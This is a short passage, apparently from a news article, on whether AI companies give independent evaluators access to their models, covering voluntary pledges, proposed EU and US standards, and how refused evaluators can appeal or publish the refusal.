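The technical remedies help only if companies choose or are required to provide access. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Apollo and AVERI want the EU to issue guidelines on what "state of the art" access means and the US government to set standards for the models it buys for high-stakes work. Without such rules, an evaluator who is refused access can appeal to the company's executives or board, as Transluce can at OpenAI, and can publish the refusal.
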